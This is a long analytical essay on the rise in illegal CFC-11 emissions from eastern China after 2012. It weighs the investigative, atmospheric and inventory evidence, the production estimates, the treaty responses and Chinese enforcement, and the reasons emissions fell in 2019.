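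The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, had already begun looking for the source of the CFC-11 soon after the May 2018 paper came out. Posing as buyers, its researchers used online trading platforms to contact 25 Chinese companies that made rigid polyurethane foam or supplied its ingredients. Caixin reports that 21 replied, from ten provinces and cities, and 18 of them said they used CFC-11.

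Foam makers usually mix two liquids, called the black agent and the white agent. Suppliers sell the white agent with the blowing agent already mixed in, so a company can make foam with CFC-11 without buying the gas separately. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*, an account of EIA's report, says that nearly all the companies used CFC-11 for most or all of their production. One representative said that the legal alternative, HCFC-141b, cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) more per tonne and worked less well.

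Several companies knew they were breaking the law. One kept a stock of the legal chemical to show inspectors. Another said local officials called before an inspection and told it to shut down the factory.

The people who made these damaging admissions had no obvious reason to falsely say they were breaking the law. But they thought they were talking to customers, so they did have a reason to exaggerate how much they could supply and how normal the practice was. The 21 companies were also not a random sample of the industry. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) calls the use of CFC-11 "common practice across the industry", but evidence from 18 companies is not enough to establish that.

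EIA later obtained foam samples from three of the Chinese companies, and laboratory tests found CFC-11 in all of them. This is the best physical evidence from the ground because it doesn't depend on what anyone said, but it covers only three companies. Caixin reports that Chinese inspectors searched 1,172 enterprises in August 2018 and found CFC-11 in materials at only 10. The true share of foam makers using CFC-11 is probably between these two results, because warnings before inspections would have lowered the official count, and the way EIA chose companies may well have raised EIA's count.

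The New York Times sent reporters to Xingfu, an industrial town in Shandong. Live Science's *The New York Times May Have Solved the Biggest Environmental Mystery* reports that some factory owners there admitted using CFC-11, and that one said he had not known it was illegal or harmed the atmosphere. Cooling Post's *CFC11 "widely produced" in China* quotes a refrigerator factory owner who told the newspaper, "Nobody came to check what we were using, so we thought it was OK." Environmental inspectors entered one factory minutes after the reporters finished their interview.

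The newspaper showed that some factories in one town, Xingfu, used CFC-11, but it did not show that they caused the global rise. One expert it quoted doubted that the town's factories were new enough or large enough to account for all of it. The two investigations also overlap, since the newspaper's story included early findings that EIA publicized at the same time in *CFC-11 Production in China* (2018).

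Neither investigation measured emissions. Caixin reports that EIA estimated China's CFC-11 emissions at 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year for 2012–2017. EIA calculated this from market information and its field research, so the figure can be no more reliable than what the companies said about their CFC-11 use. China's environment ministry denied that there was large-scale use, saying its earlier investigations had found none.

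The atmospheric study gives an amount and an approximate area, but it can't identify the industry responsible, as the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledges. The case for foam therefore depends on combining the study with EIA's evidence about foam makers. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* points out that China's foam industry is mainly in the areas where Rigby and colleagues found the increase. The match is persuasive because EIA had published its evidence ten months before the atmospheric study named the provinces.

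### Where was the gas made?

The plumes show where CFC-11 escaped, which could be far from the plant that made it. At the loss rates TEAP estimates, a hidden plant making 10,000 tonnes a year would emit 50 tonnes if well run and 1,000 tonnes if poorly controlled, while foam makers using its output could release more than 2,000 tonnes.

Even the leaky plant's 1,000 tonnes is a third of the uncertainty in the estimate for eastern China, and the well-run plant's 50 tonnes would be undetectable. Inverse modelling could therefore locate a group of foam makers and still miss the plant that supplied them, especially if the plant was in another province.

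EIA's information about production was mostly hearsay. Factory owners did not want to reveal where the chemical plants were, and one said that illegal producers moved often to avoid inspectors. A representative of another company said its CFC-11 came from unlicensed factories in Inner Mongolia, a region north and west of Hebei. Others said they made the gas themselves. According to Firstpost, one source claimed that his company's factories could make 40 tonnes of "CFC agents" a day. If they ran every day, they would make 14,600 tonnes a year, more than the entire increase in annual global emissions. The source may have been exaggerating, or counting the whole foam mixture instead of only the CFC-11 in it.

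There is firmer evidence of production in Shandong. In 2015, local environmental inspectors found that a single company there had made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 between November 2011 and October 2012. If the gas went into closed-cell foam, at most a quarter of it, about 275 tonnes, would have escaped soon afterwards. Caixin confuses production with release when it compares the 1,102 tonnes with a seventh of the extra emissions that scientists attribute to China each year. The case proves that an illegal plant in the province could produce CFC-11 on that scale, but because it predates the rise in emissions, it does not prove that such plants supplied the foam makers after 2012.

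CFC-11 could also be produced in one country and released in another. One Chinese seller told EIA that white agent containing CFC-11 could be exported without a licence, and another company said that exporters could label it as HCFC-141b. If foreign factories bought it, the plume would appear over their country even though the violation began in China. UN figures cited by Caixin show that China exported 415,000 tonnes of "other polyether materials" and 128,000 tonnes of polyurethane materials in 2012–2016. EIA thought it very possible that some of these exports contained CFC-11, but the trade figures don't show whether any did.

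### The emissions nobody could place

Chipperfield and colleagues cite an analysis that estimates the global rise for the same two periods at 13 ± 7 Gg a year. Subtracting eastern China's 7 ± 3 Gg leaves about 6 ± 8 Gg a year, if the two errors are independent. The unlocated emissions could therefore be zero, or larger than the emissions Rigby and colleagues found.

The group saw no significant increase from other eastern Asian countries, or from any other region with suitable measurements, which much of the world lacks. They wrote in Dialogue Earth that the mystery would have remained unsolved if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometers further west or south in China, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. Chance played a large part, because the foam makers happened to be upwind of two stations with long records.

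Other countries may have contributed to the remainder, but sources elsewhere in China, beyond the range of the monitoring stations at Gosan and Hateruma, would explain it equally well. *Chilling News*, published by the American environmental group NRDC, warned in 2018 that illegal manufacture might exist in other industries, provinces and countries. The lack of a detected increase in India is almost no evidence about whether emissions rose there.

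*Eastern China pinpointed as source of rogue ozone-depleting emissions* (The Conversation, 2019) argues that governments should expand the monitoring networks so that scientists can identify the next violation sooner. New stations would provide much less evidence about the violation found in 2018. Showing that emissions rose after 2012 requires frequent measurements from before 2012, which a station that opened later doesn't have. Such a station can measure what a region emits now, including gas leaking from illegal foam made years ago, but it can't readily distinguish that gas from gas leaking from older, lawful foam.

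### Paying for the measurements

The existing networks also need continued funding. The Trump administration's 2025 budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 would have eliminated all of NOAA's research laboratories. Senator Cantwell's office (2025) lists the Global Monitoring Laboratory, which analyses the CFC-11 flasks, as one of them. Ralph Keeling, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, called NOAA's work the backbone of the world's effort to track greenhouse gases and urged people to keep its stations open (Mongabay, 2025).

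Congressional leaders largely rejected the proposed science cuts in the spending bills they released for that year, according to Eos, a magazine on Earth and space science. But CU Boulder (2026), whose staff help run the laboratory, announced on April 1, 2026 that the White House budget office had not released funds for their positions and that the jobs were at risk. In a later update, the university said that the work would continue.

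The laboratory was still operating in June 2026, when its director signed NOAA's *GML Response to Panel Review Recommendations* (2026), a plan for acting on an outside review. But the administration's fiscal year 2027 budget proposal again threatens the whole sampling network, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*.

South Korean and Japanese institutions run Gosan and Hateruma, so closing NOAA's laboratory would not close those stations. Western's update shows that AGAGE was also still producing annual emission estimates in 2025. But if NOAA stopped sampling, AGAGE would lose its independent check, and a slowdown in CFC-11's decline like the one found in 2018 would be harder to distinguish from an instrument fault.

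## How much CFC-11 was made, and can the air say?

TEAP (2019) estimated that illicit producers must have made 40 to 70 Gg (40,000 to 70,000 tonnes) of CFC-11 a year from 2012 onwards to explain the rise in emissions. That is three to five times the 13 Gg rise. In 2021, scientists using combined NOAA and AGAGE measurements published a wider range of 25 to 100 Gg a year. The air samples are good evidence that production had resumed but poor evidence of how much was made, because most of the new gas probably went into foam and is still there.

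To infer production from emissions, analysts have to estimate two things that nobody measured: the share of new CFC-11 that escapes soon after a plant makes it, and the amount that old, legal foam would have released in the same years.

### What escapes at each stage

The table gives the ranges that TEAP and the atmospheric scientists have used for losses of CFC-11, from the plant to the landfill.

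| Stage | Share of the CFC-11 that escapes |
|---|---|
| Production | 0.05% in the tightest automated plants, 0.5% on average, up to 10–15% in small illicit ones |
| Blowing closed-cell foam | 17–35%, or perhaps 50% with poor practice |
| Foam in use | Under 1.5% a year in published studies, 3–4% a year judging from the air |
| Demolition or shredding | 5% in TEAP's main scenario, 15% in data from one government |
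| Landfill | About 0.5% a year |

TEAP uses different figures for production losses even within one report. Its chapter on manufacturing uses an average of 0.5 percent, while its emissions model uses 4 percent for large plants, partly to allow for variation among plants since the 1930s. Losses in foam blowing usually matter more. They depend on the type of foam and how carefully the factory works, and nobody has measured them at the Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11.

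The first two rows of the table determine the prompt release fraction, the share of new gas that reaches the air within about a year. If the plant loses a fraction *a*, and the foam maker then loses a fraction *b* of what is left,

prompt release fraction = a + (1 − a) × b

The prompt fraction is 20 percent if losses are 4 percent in production and 17 percent in foam blowing, and 42 percent if those losses are 10 and 35 percent.

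### From 13 gigagrams to a production figure

Suppose that all the new CFC-11 goes into closed-cell foam, that foam makers use it in the year it leaves the plant, and that old foam leaks exactly as much as before. In the first year, the only extra emissions are the prompt ones, so

production = extra emissions / prompt release fraction

An extra 13 Gg then implies production of 64 Gg with the lower prompt fraction and 31 Gg with the higher one.

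In later years, the new foam leaks too, so the same emissions imply less production. Suppose production stays constant and foam loses 3 percent of its gas a year. By the sixth year, five years' worth of new foam is leaking. With the lower prompt fraction, that leak equals about 11 percent of a year's production, so total emissions are 32 percent of annual production instead of 20 percent. Emissions of 13 Gg then imply 41 Gg of production instead of 64.

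| Loss in production | Loss in foam blowing | Prompt release fraction | Production implied by 13 Gg, first year (Gg) | Production implied by 13 Gg, sixth year (Gg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17% | 20% | 64 | 41 |
| 10% | 35% | 42% | 31 | 26 |
| 10% | 50% | 55% | 24 | 21 |

The estimate therefore depends on when production began as well as on how carelessly people handled the gas. Uncertainty in the rise in emissions, which was 13 ± 5 Gg a year, also widens the first-year range in the top two rows from 31–64 Gg to 19–89 Gg.

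### What was the gas for?

These calculations also assume that the gas went into closed-cell foam. If buyers had put it in aerosol cans or in soft, open-cell foam, nearly all of it would have escaped at once, and an extra 13 Gg of emissions would imply only slightly more than 13 Gg of production.

The global emissions record can't settle this. TEAP added new CFC-11 to its model in various ways to see which of them reproduced the emissions derived from air samples. Production of 70 Gg a year after 2009 fitted if it all went into closed-cell foam. But 50 Gg a year fitted too, if it went into open-cell foam or if someone simply released it. (Each scenario also included a smaller amount of new gas from 2002.)

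TEAP rejected the alternatives on commercial grounds. Makers of open-cell foam can buy dichloromethane for $0.35 to $0.70 a kilogram, while the panel had seen CFC-11 offered at $2.20. Aerosol fillers can use hydrocarbons, which are also much cheaper, and a producer who vented the gas would lose a product he could sell. By contrast, makers of rigid foam saw their legal blowing agent, HCFC-141b, become scarcer and more expensive after its phase-out began in 2013, and they could switch to CFC-11 with only slight changes to their recipes.

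This argument is sensible, and EIA's evidence from Chinese foam makers supports it. But it means the production estimate depends partly on an assumption about what a rational foam maker would buy.

### How much would old foam have leaked anyway?

The 13 Gg figure is the difference between emissions before and after 2012. Emissions should have been falling over that time, so the figure understates how much the new production added. The full excess is the difference between actual emissions and what they would have been without new production. Different methods of estimating it give very different answers.

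The simplest method is to extend the earlier trend. After correction for the effects of winds, global emissions fell by about 2 percent a year from 2002 to 2012. If that decline had continued, emissions in 2014–2018 would have been 21 ± 3 Gg a year lower than they were. Using 21 Gg instead of 13 in the table's last column raises the production estimates from 41, 26 and 21 Gg to 67, 42 and 34 Gg.

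TEAP instead estimated expected emissions from the bottom up. Its model divides the world's reported production since the 1930s among refrigeration, closed-cell foam and uses that release the gas quickly, then applies a loss rate to each stage of each product's life. Under the assumptions the panel considered most likely, including that producers had always under-reported by about 5 percent, the results were similar to the emissions derived from air samples until 2012. The panel calculated that an additional 40 to 70 Gg of production a year would close the gap that opened afterwards.

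In this model, expected emissions roughly halve in the decade after 2010, because the share of the bank that escapes each year drops from 3.6 to 1.4 percent. Much of that drop comes from assuming that chillers last only 25 years, so the last ones disappear soon after 2010 and only slow leaks from foam remain. But chillers last about 30 years in Brazil and 40 in India. When the atmospheric scientists assumed a 35-year lifetime and 10 percent more past production, the bank's loss rate stayed close to 3 percent and expected emissions fell much more slowly.

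The scientists based their own range of 25 to 100 Gg a year on the extended trend and this modified model, which together put average excess emissions for 2014–2018 at 17 to 37 Gg a year. They converted these emissions to production by assuming losses of 4 to 10 percent at the plant and 17 to 50 percent in foam blowing. Using TEAP's unmodified scenario, they got more than 100 Gg a year, well above the panel's own figure. They thought this less likely because developing countries together had reported making only 47 Gg in 1997, their peak year.

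Uncertainty about the gas's lifetime causes an error that largely cancels when scientists compare measurements from two periods, but remains when they compare measurements with an inventory. Shortening the assumed lifetime from 57.5 to 52 years adds about 10 Gg a year to the emissions derived from the air, and so to any excess over an inventory model's prediction. That increase equals most of the original 13 Gg and doesn't depend on any assumption about foam.

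TEAP's task force returned to the problem in 2021 and again varied past production, loss rates and product lifespans. Later modellers objected that it still hadn't allowed properly for how much those lifespans vary. Old foam is removed at different ages, so a model that retires it all at the same age will get the timing of its emissions wrong.

### Could a bigger bank explain it away?

The size of the old bank makes it very hard to calculate precisely how much CFC-11 was made. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an inventory estimate of up to 1,475 Gg for the bank in 2018, within a wider range of 900 to 2,300 Gg. If the bank held 1,400 Gg, each percentage point added to its annual leakage rate would add 14 Gg to annual emissions, slightly more than the whole rise. Published loss rates for foam differ by about two percentage points from the rates implied by air measurements.

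A larger or leakier bank would reduce the amount of new production needed. Megan Lickley and colleagues combined inventory records with air measurements in a statistical model, and estimated that the bank was losing 3.0 percent a year in 2006 and 2.7 percent in 2016. That is a much smaller drop than in TEAP's main scenario, so old foam and chillers would account for more of the recent emissions. Their model's predicted emissions after 2012 are still close to the extended trend, partly because the model uses the measured emissions from earlier years. This leaves an excess of about 20 Gg a year.

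TEAP also tested whether the old bank alone could account for the rise. It raised and lowered the leakage rates by half, and it assumed that past producers had made up to 40 percent more than they reported. None of these changes reproduced the rise. Higher leakage drained the bank sooner, which made the mismatch worse in later years. The panel could match the measurements without newly made CFC-11 only by letting the loss rate for foam climb from 8 percent a year before 2003 to 24 percent after 2012, and it knew of nothing that could cause such an increase.

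Regional evidence also suggests that the extra emissions did not come from old foam. Emissions from Western Europe, which has a lot of old CFC-11 foam, kept falling by 2 to 4 percent a year. For Northeast Asia, the panel tested a scenario in which foam makers had used 280 Gg in total, more than half of all the CFC-11 that developing countries ever reported making. It still concluded that old foam was not a likely source of the extra emissions there or in any other region.

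The dispute over old banks casts far more doubt on how much CFC-11 was made than on the finding that someone was making it. Even if lawful emissions had stayed flat after 2012, the excess would still be the original 13 Gg, which implies roughly 20 to 40 Gg of new production a year by the sixth year.

### Could factories have made that much?

Carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, was too plentiful to set a useful upper limit on the estimate of 40 to 70 Gg of CFC-11 a year. TEAP calculated that making that much would take 45 to 120 Gg of carbon tetrachloride, depending on how much CFC-12 the plants made at the same time. In 2016, plants making other chlorinated solvents could have supplied up to 305 Gg beyond their existing commitments.

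The number of factories doesn't narrow the estimate much either. The illegal company in Shandong made 1,102 tonnes in a year, so reaching TEAP's range would take 36 to 64 companies of that size. But a single modern plant designed to make 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year could be converted to make up to 50,000 tonnes of CFC-11. TEAP doubted that very small plants could have produced the whole amount, but it also thought conversion of an HCFC-22 plant unlikely, because such plants are monitored for compliance. If both judgements are right, the true tonnage may be towards the low end, or the producers may have used a type of plant that is monitored less closely. TEAP's other candidate was plants that make the refrigerant HFC-32, which had about 50,000 tonnes of spare capacity.

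Carbon tetrachloride in the air is a more direct clue to production, because it is used to make CFC-11. Chipperfield and colleagues report that emissions of it from eastern China rose from 6.0 ± 1.4 Gg a year in 2011–2012 to 10 ± 2 Gg in 2014–2017, then fell back. Old insulation can't account for the rise, because foam makers blew it with CFC-11, not carbon tetrachloride. The rise therefore points to production in the region, which the CFC-11 plumes alone could not establish.

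The rise in carbon tetrachloride emissions supports the case for unreported CFC-11 production but doesn't prove it. The rise is only about 1.7 standard deviations from zero, many other chemical plants emit carbon tetrachloride, and its global emissions don't closely follow those of CFC-11. We also can't tell from the rise how much CFC-11 was made. An extra 4 Gg of emissions would be 3 to 9 percent of the carbon tetrachloride that TEAP thinks the producers needed, a believable loss for careless plants, but half the production with twice the leakage rate would emit the same amount.

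### How much is still in the foam?

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate the total excess emissions for 2012–2019 at 120 to 440 Gg. The low figure comes from extending the 2002–2012 trend, and the high one from TEAP's expectations for the bank. These totals cover only gas that has already escaped. According to the report, nobody can yet say precisely how much the unreported production added to the bank.

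The scientists who combined the NOAA and AGAGE data calculated the production needed to explain each year's excess emissions, added it up, and subtracted what had already escaped. They estimated that by the beginning of 2020, unreported production had enlarged the world's bank of CFC-11 by 90 to 725 Gg.

The top of that range is eight times the bottom because two uncertainties multiply. With a prompt release fraction of 55 percent, about 0.8 tonnes go into the bank for every tonne that escapes promptly. With a fraction of 20 percent, 3.9 tonnes do, almost five times as much. The excess emissions could be 17 or 37 Gg a year, which differ by a factor of about two. The low end of the range assumes careless handling (a high prompt release fraction) and a small excess, and the high end assumes the opposite.

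The measurements downwind of China support the lower part of the range. They imply that the bank in eastern China grew by at most 112 Gg, the upper end of a 95 percent uncertainty interval. If the region produced about half of the world's excess emissions, doubling this gives about 220 Gg worldwide. This is only a rough check, because the region's share is uncertain and some of the gas could have left China inside foam ingredients or finished products before it escaped.

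The new foam will complicate monitoring for a long time, because the UNEP Ozone Secretariat expects emissions from the bank to continue for 50 years or more. If the added foam loses 3 percent of its gas a year, it was releasing between 3 and 22 Gg a year by 2020, even with no further production. Even EIA, which had campaigned on the scale of the illegal use, told the treaty's parties in July 2021 that the exact scale of the emissions and the size of the bank were unknown (EIA (2021)). Chipperfield and colleagues could estimate only that 2019 emissions were still 1 to 50 Gg above what the pre-2010 bank should have released. Some or all of that excess could have leaked from the illegal foam rather than come from new production, and the global total doesn't show how much came from each.

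## What was done about it, and why did emissions fall?

Chinese authorities raided two hidden CFC-11 plants in July 2018, two months after Montzka and colleagues published their finding. World emissions of CFC-11 were about a quarter lower in 2019 than in 2018. The discovery probably caused much of this fall, but emissions of two chemicals linked to CFC-11 production had begun to drop in eastern China before the 2018 paper came out.

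### How long each step took

| Date | Event | Months since previous event | Months since January 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Emissions begin to rise | – | – |
| November 2017 | Montzka and colleagues submit their paper | 58 | 58 |
| May 2018 | The paper is published | 6 | 64 |
| July 2018 | China raids two hidden plants | 2 | 66 |
| November 2018 | The treaty's parties adopt their first decision on CFC-11 | 4 | 70 |
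| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues name eastern China | 6 | 76 |
| November 2019 | The parties adopt a second decision | 6 | 82 |
| February 2021 | Two papers confirm that emissions have fallen | 15 | 97 |

The table counts from January 2013, so the totals may be several months too long.

Detection took far longer than the first response. The scientists took nearly five years to get a paper ready to submit, and the first raids came two months after it was published. Montzka had described the uneven decline of CFC-11 at two scientific meetings in 2016, but he was still asking then whether the cause was a real setback or a change in how the atmosphere moved and destroyed the gas.

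### What the treaty's members decided

The parties met in Quito in November 2018 and adopted *Decision XXX/3* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat). They asked the treaty's scientific and technical panels to report on where the emissions were coming from. They also asked every government to enforce the phase-out and to tell the Secretariat about any "potential deviations from compliance" that might have contributed.

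A year later, in Rome, the parties agreed on further measures. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, a government that learns it has exceeded its CFC-11 limit should explain the circumstances "without undue delay". The parties also reminded governments to correct old production reports and count unintended production, and encouraged them to keep feedstock chemicals out of illegal CFC-11 plants.

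These requests still relied on governments to report on themselves, which had already failed. To speed up detection, the parties also used the Rome decision to ask scientists to identify gaps in the monitoring network and suggest ways to tell governments about preliminary signs of unexpected emissions before a paper was finished. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Global and regional atmospheric monitoring of controlled substances* lists three later decisions on the subject.

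### The non-compliance procedure

The treaty has a formal procedure for parties that break its limits. A government can report its own failure, another government can submit evidence against it, or the Secretariat can raise a possible breach, usually one it notices in the annual figures. The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that tries to find an agreed solution. The committee sends its recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

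The parties apparently never used this procedure against China over CFC-11. Neither decision names China, finds any country in breach or refers a case to the committee. The 2018 meeting's agenda listed CFC-11 separately from the committee's recommendations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations. The committee did consider ways to deal with illegal production, but as a general problem.

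One reason the parties held back was that EIA's findings about Chinese foam makers had not been independently verified. UPI's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reported in 2018 that they would not take punitive action until that happened. The atmospheric study supporting the findings came out in May 2019. Its authors wrote in Dialogue Earth that the results "strongly suggest a violation", but by then China had been closing plants for ten months.

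Air measurements are also hard to use in a formal case, because they show where the gas escaped, not where it was made. Even production that officials find may not count, because the treaty subtracts whatever a country destroys by approved methods. The Shandong company that made 1,102 tonnes in 2011–2012 would have been a better basis for a case, since Chinese inspectors had documented that production themselves.

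China had reasons to cooperate even without a formal case. It receives money from the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries switch to safer chemicals, and the parties had included the fund in their review of compliance. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* noted that this could lead to financial penalties or to more help with the cost of complying.

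### Raids, fines and new controls in China

China described its enforcement in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the Secretariat circulated before the Rome meeting. The report lists three illegal plants, all of which the authorities dismantled or destroyed.

| Plant | Date | Carbon tetrachloride found (tonnes) | CFC-11 found (tonnes) | Criminal case in October 2019 |
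|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandong, Liaoning, behind a seafood workshop | July 2018 | 145 | None listed | On trial; one suspect had surrendered and police were looking for another |
| Mengzhou, Henan, in an idle machinery plant | July 2018 | 32.6 | 29.9 | Five suspects on bail |
| Bo'ai, Henan, in an idle resin workshop | May 2019 | About 70 | 13 | Two suspects arrested, two wanted |

The authorities also pursued users of CFC-11. Caixin reported 10 offenders among 1,172 enterprises inspected in 2018, but inspectors tested products at only 394 of those enterprises, so the inspections could not show that the practice was that rare. After laboratory retests, the authorities fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about 233,000 yuan. One foam company had described a saving of 1,000 yuan a tonne to EIA. At that rate, a company fined the average amount would still have made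 money if it had used more than about 233 tonnes before getting caught, unless the loss of its confiscated products cancelled the gain.

From June to August 2019, inspectors visited another 656 companies in 11 provinces and municipalities and tested products from 322. They sent samples from 37 of these, or 11 percent, for laboratory retesting. The year before, offenders made up 2.5 percent of the companies tested, if all 10 were among the 394. The difference suggests that the first campaign missed a good deal of illegal use. It doesn't show that such use was growing, since the second campaign concentrated on key provinces and the retests were unfinished.

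UNEP also published China's account of its longer-term measures. From June 2019, the environment ministry sent teams to all 16 enterprises that make carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, and kept inspectors on site every day. The enterprises also had to install automatic meters, and seven had done so by the end of September. This was meant to cut off the raw material for CFC-11, which is easier to monitor than small plants in borrowed workshops because it comes from large, known plants.

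Other measures made offenders easier to catch. The ministry supplied provinces with portable detectors and built regional testing laboratories. Ten producers of the refrigerant HCFC-22 set up a hotline that paid informants 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The largest reward was about twice the average fine. China also planned its own network to monitor ozone-depleting gases in the air, with measurements to begin in 2022.

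More recent rules require companies that make, sell or use these chemicals to keep records for at least three years, according to *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* by IGSD, a Washington environmental policy group. Data on production, sales and consumption are due within 15 working days of the end of each quarter. The treaty gives governments nine months after the end of each year to report their data.

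### Why did inspectors find so little?

The three raids yielded 42.9 tonnes of CFC-11 and about 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, enough to make at most about 220 tonnes more CFC-11. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an estimate that eastern China produced 118,000 tonnes of unreported CFC-11 in 2013–2018, with a range of 74,000 to 165,000. At that average rate of about 54 tonnes a day, the seized CFC-11 would be less than one day's output, and the carbon tetrachloride would have lasted about four more days.

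Some of the mismatch arises because the amount found in a raid is only what was on the premises that day, whereas the atmospheric estimate covers six years. A plant that sells its gas quickly keeps little in stock. The Shandong company made about 3 tonnes a day, so the 29.9 tonnes found at Mengzhou would be about ten days' output for a plant of that size. If all three raided plants were that large, together they could have made about 3,300 tonnes a year.

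That still leaves most of the production unexplained, because 118,000 tonnes over six years is nearly 20,000 a year. The inspectors must have missed plants, or the plants they found must have been much larger than the Shandong one. China's report doesn't show which is true, because it doesn't give the plants' capacity, and officials found no production records at the Dandong site.

Inspectors were also more likely to visit businesses they already knew about. EIA told Climate Home News that the official results understated the problem because the gas came from unregistered businesses. In a letter quoted in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, a Chinese embassy spokesperson reported that, of 19 foam enterprises EIA had targeted, officials had found no CFCs at 12 and CFC-11 at one, and were still investigating the other six. But these checks followed EIA's public report, so the companies had good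 reason to clear out their stocks first.

Chinese authorities recognized that enforcement needed strengthening, especially in local environment offices and testing facilities, according to UNEP (2019). I think the small seizures mainly show how little a late inspection can recover, and they are weak evidence against the larger estimates from atmospheric measurements.

### How far emissions fell

Two papers published in February 2021 reported the decline, one for the world and one for eastern China. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) brings their estimates together.

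| | World (Gg a year) | Eastern China (Gg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |
| Fall from the peak years to 2019 | 17 ± 7 | 10 ± 3 |

Global emissions were still about 70 Gg in 2018, so almost the whole fall came between 2018 and 2019, when they dropped by 18 ± 6 Gg. This fall is better established than the original rise of 13 ± 7 Gg, because it is three standard deviations from zero and the rise is slightly less than two.

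All three signs that had revealed the rise now reversed. The global concentration fell by only 0.3 percent a year in 2017–2018, but by late 2019 it was falling by 1.0 percent a year, faster than at any time since measurements began in the 1970s. The gap in concentration between the hemispheres shrank from 2.9 to 2.1 ppt. At the station in Hawaii, CFC-11 rose and fell with industrial pollutants in the autumns of 2017 and 2018 but no longer did so by the autumn of 2019, even though the station was still receiving air from eastern Asia.

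The speed of the fall is further evidence that the extra gas was newly made. If old foam had somehow started leaking faster in 2013, the leak would also have had to slow abruptly in 2019. Emissions from making CFC-11 and blowing foam with it, by contrast, stop when the plants and factories stop work.

Emissions may have continued to fall after that. In late 2019 and early 2020, the concentration was dropping by 2.3 ppt a year from a level of about 226 ppt. With a lifetime of 57.5 years and 23 Gg to the ppt, the one-box calculation gives

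emissions = (226 × 23 / 57.5) − (2.3 × 23) ≈ 90 − 53 = 37 Gg a year

This figure is much less reliable than the one for 2019 as a whole because it covers a short period and does not account for winds, which can shift a single year's estimate by as much as 10 Gg.

The return to earlier levels does not prove that all illegal production had stopped. NOAA estimates that 2019 emissions were still 2 to 24 Gg higher than expected, though leaks from the illegal foam would account for some of this. Continued production could have contributed less in eastern China, where measured emissions were 5 Gg in 2019. If the region's bank grew by 75 Gg, the paper's central estimate, and leaks 3 percent a year, the newer foam alone would account for about 2 Gg of that total.

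### Did the discovery cause the fall?

The scientists involved thought enforcement had worked. Qing Liang, a NASA scientist and co-author of the regional paper, told NASA that action in China, "and perhaps elsewhere", seemed to have produced the big drop. The timing supports her, because global emissions stayed high for about five years and then fell within about a year of the 2018 paper. The gap between the hemispheres began to narrow in about mid-2018, although El Niño also affects the gap, which makes the date uncertain. The pandemic can't have caused the drop, because emissions were down before the end of 2019.

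It is less clear which part of the discovery led to the fall in emissions. The paper that identified eastern China as a source came out in May 2019, too late to have started the fall, since the region's 2018 emissions were already below their peak, though still above their 2019 level. The 2018 paper did not name a country. Chinese officials learned where to look from the work of EIA and *The New York Times*. EIA published its report on July 8, 2018, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, and the first raids took place that month. But EIA had begun its investigation because of the air measurements, so without them the raids would probably have come later, if at all.

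The raids removed too little production to explain the fall. Even three plants as large as the Shandong one would account for only about a sixth of eastern China's estimated output. If enforcement caused the fall, it must have worked mainly by deterring other producers and foam makers. That is plausible, because China publicized the raids and a foam maker can change its blowing agent quickly. But enforcement didn't deter everyone, since the authorities found the Bo'ai plant ten months after they had raided Mengzhou, in the same province.

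CFC-11 plants can also release two related gases, CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, and emissions of both fell before those of CFC-11. Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's CFC-12 emissions fell from about 3.0 ± 1.2 Gg a year before 2017 to 0.8 ± 0.9 in 2017–2019. Carbon tetrachloride emissions began to fall in about 2017, and averaged 10.9 ± 2.0 Gg a year in 2014–2017 and 6.2 ± 1.4 in 2018–2019. If these gases came from CFC-11 plants, production in the region was already shrinking one or two years before CFC-11 emissions fell, and before the 2018 paper was published.

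Chinese officials had known about the problem before then. Local inspectors documented the Shandong company's production in 2015. Climate Home News also describes a 2016 government document, found by EIA, showing that authorities in the province knew of large-scale illegal activity. Officials may have closed other plants without announcing it. But CFC-11 emissions stayed high through 2017, so any earlier enforcement had not stopped foam makers from getting the gas.

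Producers could also have moved. In the atmospheric studies, "eastern China" means nine provinces and cities that the two island stations can monitor. These include Liaoning but not Henan, where the authorities found two of the three plants. If production shifted from Shandong to Henan in 2016 or 2017, the stations would have detected less CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride while foam makers in Shandong and Hebei kept releasing CFC-11. Nobody has shown that this happened, but an EIA source said that illegal producers moved often.

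The early decline in the two gases is also uncertain. If the errors are independent, the drop in CFC-12 is about 1.5 standard deviations from zero, and the drop in carbon tetrachloride, which has many other sources, is about 1.9. This evidence casts doubt on the claim that discovery caused the entire fall, but it is too weak to show that production would have ended without discovery.

Some of the fall may also have happened outside eastern China, the region the studies could measure. Eastern China accounts for 60 ± 30 percent of the global decline. Subtracting its 10 ± 3 Gg from the world's 17 ± 7 Gg leaves 7 ± 8 Gg, so the fall elsewhere could be zero or larger than the fall in eastern China. If emissions did fall elsewhere, Chinese enforcement may still explain it, because some of those emissions could have come from Henan or other parts of China, or from countries whose foam makers bought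 mixtures containing Chinese CFC-11. The publicity could equally have deterred producers elsewhere who had no connection with China.

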